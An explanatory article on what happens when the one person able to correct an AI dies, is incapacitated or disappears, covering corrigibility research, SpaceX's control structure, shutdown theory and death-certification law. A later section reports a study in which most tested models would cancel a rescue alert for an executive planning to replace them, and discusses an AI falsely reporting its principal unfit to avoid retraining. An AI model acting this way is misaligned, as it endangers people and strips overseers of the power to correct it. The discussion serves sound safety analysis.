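# Death, incapacity or disappearance of the person who can correct an AI

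## One person with the authority to correct an AI

In AI safety research, a corrigible AI is one disposed to help its principal find and fix its flaws, even if that means being changed or shut down. The principal is the person or body whose orders and corrections the developers build the AI to accept. Correction authority is the recognised power to instruct, retrain, pause or shut down the AI, and a person who has it is called the holder. Some designs give all of this authority to one person, who could die, have a stroke or go missing. Anyone who adopts such a design has to decide beforehand what should happen when the holder can no longer correct the AI.

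Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, illustrate the idea with a person who asks an AI for a cup of coffee. Before bringing it, a corrigible AI checks that the cup will not burn the person, that nobody will be upset at losing the coffee and that it will not spill on the way. The AI works in steps that an onlooker can follow, interrupt and reverse. It stops if the person calls out "stop", and it shuts down without protest if the person orders it to.

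This property is different from kindness. In another example from Potham and Harms, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They count this as a failure, along with an AI's refusal to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, because in both cases the AI pursues some aim other than the principal's power to correct it. An AI of this kind behaves about as well as its principal does, so the most important moral decision is who that principal should be. Potham and Harms accept this drawback and ask for safeguards on the human side, including certification of principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits on some harmful acts no matter who orders them, but their list doesn't include a rule for succession.

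*Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, by Potham and Harms, deals mostly with a single designated principal and leaves oversight by teams or democratic bodies to later research. One reason to name an individual is that it simplifies the problem. When two principals disagree, the AI has to decide which of them to obey, and that takes the same judgement that corrigibility was supposed to leave with people. Having one principal also makes it easier to hold a person responsible for what the AI does. These are reasonable grounds for starting with one person, though the paper proposes a programme of experiments and reports no results from them.

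The drawback is that the arrangement then depends on one person staying alive and mentally capable. The AI that Potham and Harms describe asks for advice before it does anything irreversible or ambiguous, which works only while somebody answers. Harms has written separately about the case of a dead principal. A committee would keep working after losing a member, but it would need rules on quorum and deadlock, and it could still lose too many members at once to function.

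### Training, access and ownership

"Control of an AI" can mean three different things, and one person may have all of them or only one.

Developers can train or configure an AI to recognise a particular person as its principal. Potham and Harms propose comparing several ways to do this. Developers could describe the principal in a standing text that the AI reads before every task, or fine-tune that knowledge into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They could also keep the information in an outside database, or let the AI learn about the principal over a long conversation. The choice affects succession, because anyone with access can replace a name in a text within a minute, whereas changing the weights takes further training, and what the AI has learned over months of conversation has no single line to edit. Potham and Harms would score each method on, among other things,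 how easily people can update it and how well it resists manipulation. These two criteria conflict when the principal dies, because a method that lets a rightful successor take over easily tends to help an impostor too.

Technical access is the practical ability to act on the system, through passwords, cryptographic keys or entry to the building where the servers run. It does not depend on job title, so a system administrator may be able to stop an AI that the chief executive could not stop alone. If only one person knows a key, it can be lost when that person dies.

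Legal control is the right to direct the company that owns the AI. It works through other people. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers decide who gets access and what goes into the next round of training.

A founder may hold the legal right to correct an AI, the keys needed to do it and the AI's recognition of her authority. While she is well, nobody need notice that these are separate. If she dies, her shares pass to an executor, who has the right to give orders but cannot carry them out. The only working keys are with an engineer who has no right to give orders. The AI still recognises only the founder, so it may reject both of them. An arrangement for the holder's death has to bring the right, the keys and the AI's recognition back together, and a document that deals only with the shares will not do that.

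### Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI

One person, Elon Musk, has legal control of SpaceX, which acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, and he holds the great bulk of Class B. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, described removal as effectively a vote by Musk on himself. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, but the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that this arrangement is unusual because the board normally decides whether to remove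 a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder has to act through the board.

Press reports disagree about Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put it at roughly 79% in April, on about 42% of the equity, and Tully (2026) gave the same numbers in May in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* gives roughly 85%. That figure matches the ownership table in the filing, but Ervine (2026) points out in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that it describes the position before the offering. The table also counts 350 million Class B shares that Musk could acquire by exercising options. SpaceX gave 82.4% for the shares he would actually hold after the sale, or 82.3%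 if the banks handling it used their full option to buy more. SpaceX has since completed the sale, so about 82% is the best figure for his position at listing.

Whether Musk can be removed, though, depends less on his overall percentage than on his share of Class B, which is 93.6% with the options included, according to the ownership table. His overall percentage could fall a long way without making him removable. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, make the related point that he could sell any fraction of his stake and keep his lock on control.

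His Class B shares could keep their ten votes each after he dies. A Class B share normally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when it changes hands, including by operation of law, but the filing exempts transfers to family members and certain trusts, as well as some transfers for estate or succession planning. Its summary of the conversion rules does not list death or disability among the events that end the extra votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude that control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and they complain that the prospectus does not identify these people.

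The Elon Musk Revocable Trust, of which Musk is trustee, holds about 3.79 billion of the roughly 5.70 billion Class B shares outstanding after the offering, or two-thirds of the class. If the shares stayed in the trust, the next trustee could alone elect a majority of the directors. Musk can now also vote a further 1.3 billion Class B shares of restricted stock, which carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company but vest only while he remains employed. If those shares lapsed at his death, the trust would hold a larger fraction of Class B.

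Incapacity is harder to deal with than death. If a director dies, the charter lets the remaining directors fill the empty seat. But a chief executive who is alive and can no longer make decisions keeps his seat, and he can't be removed without his own votes. Someone would first have to establish that he could no longer act as trustee or shareholder, perhaps under the terms of a private trust document, and that finding might decide who controls SpaceX and with it xAI. Some founders' charters contain disability clauses for this purpose. Musk has recognized the problem, at least at Tesla, his car company. According to Mint, he told investors in 2025 that he wanted more control there, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

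Musk's votes in SpaceX let him choose the people who choose the people who train Grok, and each step takes time and can fail if someone refuses. Those votes do not make him Grok's principal, because an AI's own notion of its principal is separate from voting control of the company. Developers could train a model to recognise a person who owns no shares, or to recognise an office such as "the chief executive", in which case the principal would change when the company put someone new in the post. SpaceX shows how much legal control can depend on one person staying alive, and how little the public may know about who comes next, but it is not evidence about how any AI would respond.

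### What an arrangement has to contain

Suppose a woman owns a chain of warehouses and is the only person with the authority to correct the AI that runs them. A workable plan for her absence has four parts. The first is a trigger, such as three days without an answer to any message. The second is someone to decide whether she is really unable to act. She might choose her doctor and her lawyer, acting together. The third is a stand-in to correct the AI while she cannot, with a statement of what that person may do. Her deputy, for instance, might have the power to pause the AI but not to retrain it. The fourth is a rule for her return, so that the AI and the staff know whether she regains her authority as soon as she recovers or only after somebody has confirmed that she is well.

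Such a plan can go wrong in two ways. One is a false finding, in which people declare the holder dead, incapable or missing when she could act. For example, the owner may have been sailing out of reach of a telephone and come home to find that her deputy has taken over. The other is a missed finding, in which the holder can't act but hasn't been declared unable to. She may have had a stroke while an assistant goes on sending approvals from her account, so everyone believes she is still in charge and the AI treats her as if she were.

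A plan cannot eliminate both false findings and missed ones, because any trigger sensitive enough to detect every stroke will sometimes fire when the holder is only away sailing. Let *p* be the probability that the holder cannot act, *F* the harm from a false finding and *M* the harm from a missed one. Handing over authority does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a false finding would be nine times as harmful as a missed one, the people deciding should wait until they are more than 90% sure that the holder cannot act.

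*M* grows with time, since an hour without a holder may do almost no harm and a year a great deal, so the required confidence falls. *F* depends heavily on the stand-in's powers. If the owner turns out to be at sea, a deputy who can only pause the AI does limited damage, but one who can retrain it may leave her with an AI that no longer recognises her. One therefore cannot sensibly choose the trigger before deciding what the stand-in may do.

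The formula also assumes that nobody has manipulated the evidence used to estimate *p*. That is reasonable if a storm has cut off the owner's telephone, but not if a rival with an interest in the outcome has hidden her messages or bribed her doctor. Such a rival will manufacture whatever evidence the plan accepts, so a more sensitive trigger may only make the rival's work easier.

### Death as a limit on personal rule

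The holder's death is a fault to design against, but in politics such deaths have also been useful because they limit how long one person can rule. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider ageing and death among the reasons why no individual's rule has lasted indefinitely. A dictator's position rests largely on personal loyalties and on fear of him, which a successor inherits imperfectly if at all, and the successor has aims of his own. Lieutenants who expect the dictator to die soon also start to look after their own futures. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than three decades until he died in November 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in June 1977.

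The system a ruler has built can outlast the ruler. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice. But each transfer gave a different person the power to change course and gave others at least an opening to resist.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could weaken the limit that death places on personal rule, because software does not age and its operators can copy it exactly. An AI that kept enforcing a dead ruler's last instructions, and accepted correction from nobody else, would extend his rule past his death in a way that no human guard or minister could. If the authority to correct the AI passed automatically to an heir he had chosen, the result would look more like a dynasty. If it passed to a wider body, such as a court or a legislature, death would limit personal rule much as it has before. Whoever writes the succession rule for a powerful AI is choosing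 among these outcomes, even if they don't see the choice as political.

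## What a corrigible AI does when its principal dies or disappears

Max Harms proposes that an AI should shut itself down when its principal dies, unless the principal has named a successor. The proposal appears in one of his 2024 short stories about Cora, an imaginary household AI, and Prince, her only principal. An AI that follows this rule does not keep enforcing a dead principal's wishes, so it avoids the extension of personal rule that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warned about.

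Harms wrote the stories to show what corrigible behaviour looks like, and he says nobody should use a powerful AI as casually as Prince uses Cora. The stories describe a goal, but they aren't evidence that developers can train an AI to meet it or that any existing model does.

### Cora's response to Prince's death

If Prince dies unexpectedly, Cora first tries to write a note explaining that she no longer has a principal. If she is wrong about his death, the note would help people understand what she was thinking. Soon afterward, even if she has found no good way to tell anyone, she puts herself into what Harms calls a coma, a shutdown from which somebody could later wake her.

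If Cora was carrying out an instruction when Prince died, she finishes it as usual before she enters the coma. Prince can also leave instructions that replace the coma. He may have told her to destroy herself, or he may have appointed a successor or an interim principal, in which case she becomes corrigible to that person. Harms calls this behaviour graceful obsolescence, and he has Cora do the same if Prince has been missing for a long time without explanation. He doesn't say how long, and choosing that length is the main difficulty with any timeout.

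Stopping early makes sense when the stop does little harm and can be reversed. In the warehouse formula, the harm *F* from a false finding would then be only the harm from an unnecessary outage. If running with nobody to correct mistakes is nine times as harmful, Cora should stop once the chance that Prince is gone reaches 10%.

The rule has a large gap. It covers a principal who dies or is absent, but not one who is present and can no longer make decisions. If Prince had a stroke, he might still give many orders, some of them confused, and Cora is generally obedient. In another story, Prince orders her to sacrifice his life to save five other people, and before obeying she checks repeatedly that he understands the choice and is thinking clearly. So Harms expects her to notice confusion, but he doesn't say what she should do if it never clears up.

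It is also unclear who may wake her. Harms accepts that while Cora is in a coma, people may change her, revive her or destroy her. If Prince named nobody, her next principal will in practice be whoever controls her computer. Harms considers a case in which an intruder holds Prince at gunpoint and makes him order Cora to shut down, so that the intruder can alter her. He admits that he isn't sure what a corrigible AI should do. An intruder who killed Prince would not need the order, since Cora would shut herself down. The coma is therefore safe only if somebody has also secured the computer.

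Naming a successor fills this gap, provided Cora can tell a real appointment from a forged one. When Prince asks her to accept his friend Harry as a second principal, she warns him that it seems a bad idea and obeys only after making sure he means it. Prince could confirm his choice of heir in the same way while he is alive, but he can't vouch for a letter found after his death. In 2024, Harms was pessimistic about whether models could make such checks. He observed that if he told ChatGPT he was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, it did not ask for proof.

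A year later, Potham and Harms adapted many of the Cora stories into examples for teaching a language model about corrigibility, but none of their examples has a principal who is dead or missing. A developer who used the set unchanged would be relying on the model to work out the right response from examples of other situations.

### Long orders and people who depend on the system

Finishing the last order is sensible if the order was to buy bread. In a more worrying example, Prince tells Cora to build a computer-chip factory and to make copies of herself to speed up the work. She later realises that a toxic by-product is accumulating, so she tells Prince, explains the options and lets him decide. If he had died before she noticed, a rule to finish the order would have her and her copies complete the factory with nobody to tell about the waste.

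Cora normally asks questions while carrying out an order. When Prince tells her to draw cats, she stops after some hours to check whether he wanted only a few pictures. A task that runs for months will raise many such questions, and once Prince is dead, nobody will answer even the first. A reasonable amendment would let Cora continue only until she would first have consulted him. That point probably never comes with the bread, but it might come the same afternoon with the factory. A standing order such as "keep the warehouses stocked" has no natural end, so after his death it should permit her only to leave things in a safe state.

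Harms allows a corrigible AI to tidy up before it shuts down. In one example, Cora is painting Prince's car when he orders her to shut down, and she asks whether she should first put the paint away so that it doesn't spill. If Prince were dead, she would have to decide this herself, but closing a tin of paint would be easy to justify.

The case is harder if the AI keeps a store of vaccines cold or schedules operations in a hospital. The people who would suffer from a shutdown aren't Cora's principals, and in Harms's theory she gives their welfare no weight of its own. In one example, she finds a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers but doesn't mention it, because she sees no way to make money from it and doesn't care about its humanitarian value. The theory therefore gives her no reason to keep the vaccines cold unless doing so counts as finishing her last order.

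It is better to make the shutdown harmless in advance than to let the AI keep running whenever people depend on it, which would leave the most useful systems operating longest without correction. The refrigerators could hold their last temperature setting without the AI, and the hospital could keep staff who know how to run the schedule by hand. Operators would presumably be tempted to skip these preparations because they cost money while the principal is alive and well.

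### The AI's interest in its principal's health

The theory that requires Cora to stop when Prince dies also gives her a reason to keep him alive. In one story she sees a rusty nail sticking out of the garage wall. Prince might injure himself on it and become very ill or die. He could then no longer correct her, which would be among the worst outcomes from her point of view. She checks that she can remove the nail without damaging the wall and that she could put it back if he wanted it there. Then she takes it out, stores it safely and tells him.

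The AI's concern for its principal has narrow limits. Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the AI buys its principal's favourite foods on the theory that a hungry person is worse at correcting mistakes, though it may suggest a trip to the shop. The AI can also overlook slow damage. In a story about the drawbacks of corrigibility, Prince comes to rely on an AI called Cora for physical work and gradually loses his fitness. Cora considers each task separately, so she doesn't raise the matter until his health has begun to suffer.

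Prince's drinking is a more serious test. He likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which makes him less able to correct Cora for the evening and more likely to fall ill or die early. She has discovered a drug that would remove his desire for alcohol. She could say nothing, suggest that he stop and offer him the drug, or give it to him without asking. She expects that talking to him won't work, and that if she drugged him he would later be glad of it, even if she told him what she had done.

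Cora chooses to make the suggestion, and Prince turns it down. Drugging him would immediately make him better at correcting her, so a simple rule of maximising his ability to correct would favour it. Harms has her refuse because the act might shift power from Prince to her, and because such interventions often have bad indirect effects. Prince's later approval would not be enough to justify drugging him, since Cora would have altered him to suit her own view of what he needed.

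I think the drinking story is more relevant to incapacity than Harms acknowledges. An AI that is allowed to decide when its principal's mind needs repair can also decide that he is no longer fit to give orders. In both cases, the decision is about the person who would normally check it.

### Shutdown instructability without an overseer

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define mathematically when a human controls an AI's shutdown. In their model, the AI acts, the human either requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the AI then responds. *H* = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, and *S* = 0 means that the AI and any agents it has created shut down. *U* is the human's utility, with zero as neutral.

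An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. First, it is obedient, meaning that it would shut down (*S* = 0) with probability 1 if the human requested it (*H* = 0). This is written P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where "do" means supposing that the request has been made, however unlikely it is. Second, the AI ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that he requests a shutdown whenever, on the information he has, stopping the AI would give higher expected utility than letting it continue. Third, the AI is cautious, meaning that the human's expected utility under a shutdown is at least zero. Without this third condition, an AI could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that any AI meeting all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero.

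An AI that was worth running while its overseer could stop it may not be worth running after the overseer dies, even if the AI itself has not changed. Suppose that an AI left running for another month has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of developing a fault that does 200 units of harm unless somebody stops it. If an alert overseer would stop the faulty AI in time, the month is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. If the overseer has died and nobody else is watching, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 units.

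An AI can still satisfy the definition by shutting itself down when it has no overseer. Continuing and stopping then lead to the same result, so the AI never needs a request that doesn't come. This supports Cora's coma, provided that the AI is also cautious. If a shutdown would spoil the vaccines, the condition fails, but it was already failing while the principal was alive and should have been fixed then.

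The model also helps when a report of the principal's death is false. Carey and Everitt define a weaker form of obedience, which requires only that the AI never ignores a request in situations that can actually occur. If one uses the AI's own beliefs to decide what can occur, an AI that is certain its principal is dead meets this requirement even if it would ignore him if he returned. Full obedience rules that out, because it requires the AI to be ready to obey even a request that it believes could never be made.

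Some proposed training methods would not produce this readiness. Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward so that it has no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt show that this method secures only the weaker form of shutdown instructability, and their result assumes that every instruction has some chance of arriving. That assumption fails when the AI is convinced that its principal is dead. Causal indifference, a later variant, does not need the assumption because it has the AI plan for a shutdown request regardless of how likely one is, but it still needs a separate guarantee that the human will be vigilant.

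Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. Their alternative is shutdown alignment, in which the AI stops whenever stopping is better for the human, without waiting to be told. If its principal died, such an AI might infer his wishes from their earlier dealings and keep acting on them. That could suit a family business whose owner died suddenly, as long as the AI has understood him correctly. But if it has misunderstood him, he can no longer correct it, and corrigibility was supposed to protect people from such misunderstandings.

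An heir with different aims could also object that an AI loyal to the previous owner's presumed wishes may get in her way. Carey and Everitt test whether a human is in control by asking what would happen if he changed his mind, and they prove that a shutdown-aligned AI can fail this test. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates and disobeys its user but correctly works out when he would be better off without it. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be an obstacle. The heir is in much the same position as a user who has changed his mind.

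More recent mathematical work does not obviously remove the need for a living person. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines five separate objectives in a strict order of priority. They are deference to the human, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task itself. Nayebi offers proofs of corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simplified model in which a human can turn the AI off. Preserving access to the switch is useful to a successor, but it gives the AI no way to identify who that successor is.

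### Harms's formal measure and its flaws

Harms also tried to write a formula for corrigibility, and it gives a different answer from his story. He starts with power, meaning the degree to which a person's values shape the world through their actions. He imagines a queen who orders food from her servants. If they always bring what she orders, she has a lot of power over her diet. If they ignore her orders and bring her favourite dish because they can read it in her face, she eats well but has no power over her diet, since her orders make no difference.

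To measure this, one takes the value of the outcome when the person acts on her own values and subtracts the value of the outcome when her action comes from some other, randomly chosen set of values. An AI's empowerment of its principal is the amount by which it raises this power, compared with an AI that does nothing. Harms then defines

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity of values,

where the second factor compares the values the principal has with those he would have had if the AI had done nothing. It falls if the AI changes what he wants, and it is meant to discourage brainwashing.

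A dead man can't affect the world by acting on his values, so his power is zero whatever the AI does. Once Prince is certainly dead, the formula gives the same score to a coma, to finishing the factory and to anything else Cora might do. Harms acknowledged when he published the formula that it contained no account of how the AI should behave if it believed its principal was dead.

If there is some chance that Prince is alive, then under the formula the AI should behave as though he were, even if the chance is only 1%, because the possibilities in which he is dead contribute nothing. It would stay switched on to be ready for his instructions, which is the wrong answer by the standard of the story. Harms noticed a related effect when the principal is alive. An AI following the formula would not shut down before the principal spoke, even if it knew that he wanted it to, because it would lose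 the ability to respond to anything else he might say.

Extending the measure over time makes the problem worse. Harms first considered averaging the score over every moment. The moments after Prince's death would add nothing to the score, so the AI would serve Prince's earlier self indefinitely. Harms saw the problem for living people, who could never fully cancel an old command under this version. He preferred to give most weight to the present, which keeps the AI from obeying the dead, but every option again scores zero after Prince dies.

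A year later Harms withdrew the formula because of a more basic fault. It subtracts a baseline, so an AI can raise its score by making the baseline worse. In his example, the AI obeys when a person's orders don't match her values and makes the world as bad as possible when they do. This AI would score well under the formula. But people's orders usually match their values, so it would usually do harm. Harms considered dropping the subtraction, but then an AI with unclear orders would have a reason to pursue whatever most people's values have in common, perhaps by gathering power. An AI whose principal has died would be in a similar position, since it receives no orders. Harms concluded that the formula was useful mainly as a warning.

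Harms also became less confident about correcting mistakes after training. Part of the original case for corrigibility was that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers find its remaining faults and make it more corrigible. He now thinks this argument overlooks that a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the AI, or even a new design. He also expects developers to run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI behaves well in unfamiliar circumstances. Mistakes are especially hard to learn from when a principal dies, because a fault may appear only after the person who would have corrected it is gone.

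None of this refutes the story about Cora, which never depended on the formula. But it does mean that the rule for a dead principal rests on intuition, because there is no theory to derive it from. In an interview with Wilbin, Harms called his whole approach "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing the development of more capable AI would be much wiser, if possible. He also said that practically nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

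### Authority that belongs to an institution

Developers can avoid some of these problems by making the principal an organisation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company intends its Claude models to behave, lists the principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its models, and the users. It puts no named individual at the top. Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle disagreements among the principals about safety. If the chief executive died, the model would still have the same principal, and the company would appoint a successor.

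The constitution also requires less than Harms does. Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop. Anthropic says this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, and wants the model to have good values of its own. Harms considers this mixture risky because an AI with other aims may find reasons to resist correction. But the mixture has an advantage if the chain of command breaks, because a model that cares about a hospital's patients has some reason to shut down carefully, while Cora has none beyond her orders.

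An institution can become unable to make decisions while it still legally exists. Two groups of directors may each claim to be the board, the company may be bankrupt, or its rules may make decisions depend on one person's votes, as SpaceX's do on Musk's. In each case, who may correct the AI depends on which humans are "appropriately sanctioned", and the model is badly placed to settle a dispute in company law. For some of these cases, the constitution's answer is close to Cora's. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority, such as by stealing the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should not resist shutdown or choose a new overseer.

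Anthropic warns that training is imperfect and that its models may not always behave as the constitution describes. It also expects to revise the document and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution is therefore good evidence of one developer's aims, but weaker evidence of what a Claude model would do if two people each claimed to speak for Anthropic.

### An AI's report that its principal is unfit

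An AI that works with its principal every day may be the first to notice that he forgets last week's decisions or approves contradictory orders. Its records could help a doctor. Its opinion that he is unfit is harder to rely on, because a finding of incapacity would change who can correct the AI.

An AI with aims that its principal would remove has a reason to get rid of him. Anthropic's researchers tested an extreme version of this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one scenario, an executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel it. *Agentic Misalignment* acknowledges that the situation was highly contrived, and a model may well treat such a story as fiction or a test. The result therefore doesn't show how often models would do this in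 real use, and developers have since replaced the models tested. But much less would have to go wrong with a model for it to exaggerate its principal's forgetfulness than for it to let him die.

A loyal AI may also be unreliable in the opposite direction, saying that its principal is well when they are not. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, armed men come to the door and ask where the principal is. The AI misleads them without telling an outright lie, because they might injure or imprison the person who corrects it. Potham and Harms count this as corrigible. The AI's behaviour is understandable, but it might see two doctors with a court order as a similar threat, so its assurance that the principal is perfectly well is also weak evidence.

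An AI's report that its principal is unfit is weaker evidence the more often the AI would say the same of a fit principal. Suppose that 2% of principals of a certain age are unfit, and that the AI reports 90% of the unfit ones and 5% of the fit ones. A report then raises the probability of unfitness from 2% to about 27%. If the AI's interest in the outcome leads it to report 45% of the fit ones, a report raises the probability only to about 4%. Both figures are far below the 90% required in the warehouse example before a powerful stand-in took over. The AI's average error rate may also understate how unreliable its reports are when the principal is about to retrain it, because that is when a self-interested AI would make false ones.

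An AI's report that its principal is unfit should start an inquiry by people, but should not by itself transfer any authority. The AI can supply the original messages and the times it received them, which others can compare with copies it doesn't control. A second AI could review the same material, though one from the same developer may share the first one's faults. It would also help to make the reporting AI pause until humans had examined the principal. An AI that wanted to keep working would then gain nothing from a false report, but one that preferred the likely successor might still accept the pause.

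## Defining death, incapacity and disappearance

A holder who has died, is in a coma or is lost at sea leaves their AI without correction, but each case requires different proof. Death is permanent, and someone trained to examine a body can usually confirm it within minutes. Incapacity comes in degrees, may vary from day to day and is sometimes temporary. Disappearance means that other people don't know where the holder is, even though the holder may be healthy and know their own location.

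### Death and death certificates

The United Kingdom has no statutory definition of death, so its courts rely on medical guidance. In *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. A person loses both when the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, permanently stops working.

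There are three ways to establish that a person has died. Decapitation or decomposition is sufficient proof. More often, a nurse, paramedic or doctor watches the person for at least five minutes, finds no consciousness, breathing or circulation, and then checks that the pupils do not react to light. If a ventilator is keeping the body supplied with oxygen, two experienced doctors test the brainstem's reflexes and the ability to breathe, then repeat all the tests. Doctors confirm about 1,500 deaths a year in the UK this way.

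An AI should not apply the five-minute rule to data from its principal's watch, because the five minutes count only once somebody has decided not to attempt resuscitation or to stop it. A woman whose heart has stopped may still recover while paramedics are working on her. Conversely, a ventilator can keep a pulse going after death. The Academy strongly recommends that whoever confirms a death be in the room, except in circumstances as extraordinary as the COVID-19 pandemic. It also says this person should not be acting for the organ transplant service at the time. An arrangement for correcting an AI could similarly bar doctors who work for the holder's successor from confirming the holder's death.

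American law has not settled when some patients on ventilators are dead. Most states use the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that originated in 1980 (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under this law, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. But parts of the brain can keep working in people whom doctors have declared dead, according to OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024). The commission that drafts model laws for the states tried to settle the matter but paused in 2023 without a consensus. A plan for an AI can avoid the issue, because a patient in this condition cannot give orders whether or not she is legally dead. Her stand-in can act because she is incapacitated, and only the date when a permanent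 successor takes over depends on the legal definition of death.

The people who act on a death will rarely have seen the body. They will have a certificate, which is weaker evidence than the examination behind it. Under the Uniform Probate Code, another American model law, a certified copy of a death certificate is "prima facie" evidence of the death, its time and place, and the identity of the dead person (*Section 1-107. Evidence of Death or Status*, 2015), so a court accepts it until somebody produces evidence against it. A relative could challenge the certificate with a recent photograph of the holder, for example.

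In England and Wales, the medical certificate is mainly about the cause of death. Since September 2024, a second, independent doctor, the medical examiner, has reviewed the proposed cause in every case that does not go to a coroner. According to *An overview of the death certification reforms* (2024), any doctor who attended the patient during their life may now complete the certificate. Previously, a doctor who had not seen the patient in the last 28 days, or had not seen the body, had to refer the case to a coroner. The review should catch a doctor who misreads or hides a cause of death, but it is less suited to catching a misidentified body.

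Authorities sometimes record a living person as dead. In the Russian city of Vladimir, a 62-year-old man went into hospital in spring 2025 and stayed until December. In June, somebody found a body in the flat he shared with his brother. Relying on the brothers' resemblance and a passport, the authorities recorded the man in hospital as dead instead of his brother. A relative collected the death certificate in September. Prosecutors have since sued to annul the record, according to 33live.ru's *Во Владимире инвалида по документам объявили умершим вместо брата* (2026).

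Accidental errors are rare, though. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found 12,504 of them (0.22%) to be wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* gives the usual rate as a third of 1%. Banks and health insurers act on these records automatically, so a living person can lose her bank account and medical cover at once and has to visit an SSA office with original identity documents to get them back. An AI connected to the same list would lock out its holder in the same way.

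If 0.22% of records are wrong, a record of the holder's death makes it about 99.8% likely that she is dead, well above the 90% in the warehouse example. But that rate comes from the whole population, and few people have a rival who would gain control of a powerful AI by having them recorded as dead. Lal Bihari, a 20-year-old Indian man, discovered in 1975 that he was officially dead. His uncle had bribed officials to inherit a small plot of farmland, and Bihari campaigned for 19 years before he was legally alive again (Villazon, 2026, *A man was declared dead by mistake for 19 years*). When British officials listed a Liverpool woman as dead by mistake in 2022, they corrected the error within a week. The holder of a valuable AI has more reason to worry about fraud than about an honest mistake, so her plan should require a witness who knew her and saw the body, as well as the certificate.

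### Disappearance and the presumption of death

Whether a person counts as missing depends on who is asked. California's *Probate Code section 12401*, as published by Public.Law, applies to a person who has not been seen or heard from for five years by "those who are likely to have seen or heard from that person". The warehouse owner might send her AI no messages for a week while phoning her sister every evening. An AI that counted only its own messages would treat her as missing, although a call to her sister would show that she isn't.

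English law treats a missing person as alive until somebody proves otherwise, as the official guidance *Guardianship of Missing Persons* explains. At common law, judges could presume death after seven years without news, and Parliament kept that period in the *Presumption of Death Act 2013*. The High Court must declare a missing person dead if it is satisfied either that she has died or that nobody has known her to be alive for at least seven years. The court need not wait seven years if there is strong evidence that she died, such as the sinking of a ship she had boarded. If the only evidence is seven years without news, the court must date her death at the end of that period. She was therefore legally alive until then, and a successor whose authority began at her death would have had no authority during those seven years.

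The Uniform Probate Code uses five years instead of seven, and also requires a diligent search and no satisfactory explanation for the absence. Maine Legislature's *§1-106. Evidence as to death or status* and Arizona Legislature's *14-1107. Determination of death and status; rules* follow it closely. If the holder left a letter saying she was joining a remote monastery, five years of silence might not be enough to presume her dead.

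The English procedure makes it harder for a rival to have the holder declared dead while she is only travelling. An applicant who is not a close relative must have a sufficient interest in the result, every applicant must advertise the application, and the court can order third parties to hand over information about whether she is alive. In a judgment available from The National Archives, the High Court considered a statement made on behalf of the Foreign Office. The court understood that national security required the sources to stay secret, but it gave only limited weight to assertions by a witness who had no knowledge of the underlying facts. A company's announcement that its missing founder had died would deserve similar caution if it relied on unnamed security advisers.

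A declaration of presumed death becomes final when the time for an appeal runs out, normally after 21 days, according to Missing People's *Presumption of Death in England and Wales*. It then applies to everyone and for all purposes. If the missing person comes home, the court can revoke the declaration, but their marriage stays dissolved and their property does not return automatically. The court may order some of it returned, ordinarily only if somebody applies within five years of the declaration, and it cannot take anything from someone who bought it in good faith. Nobody may apply for a declaration that the monarch is dead.

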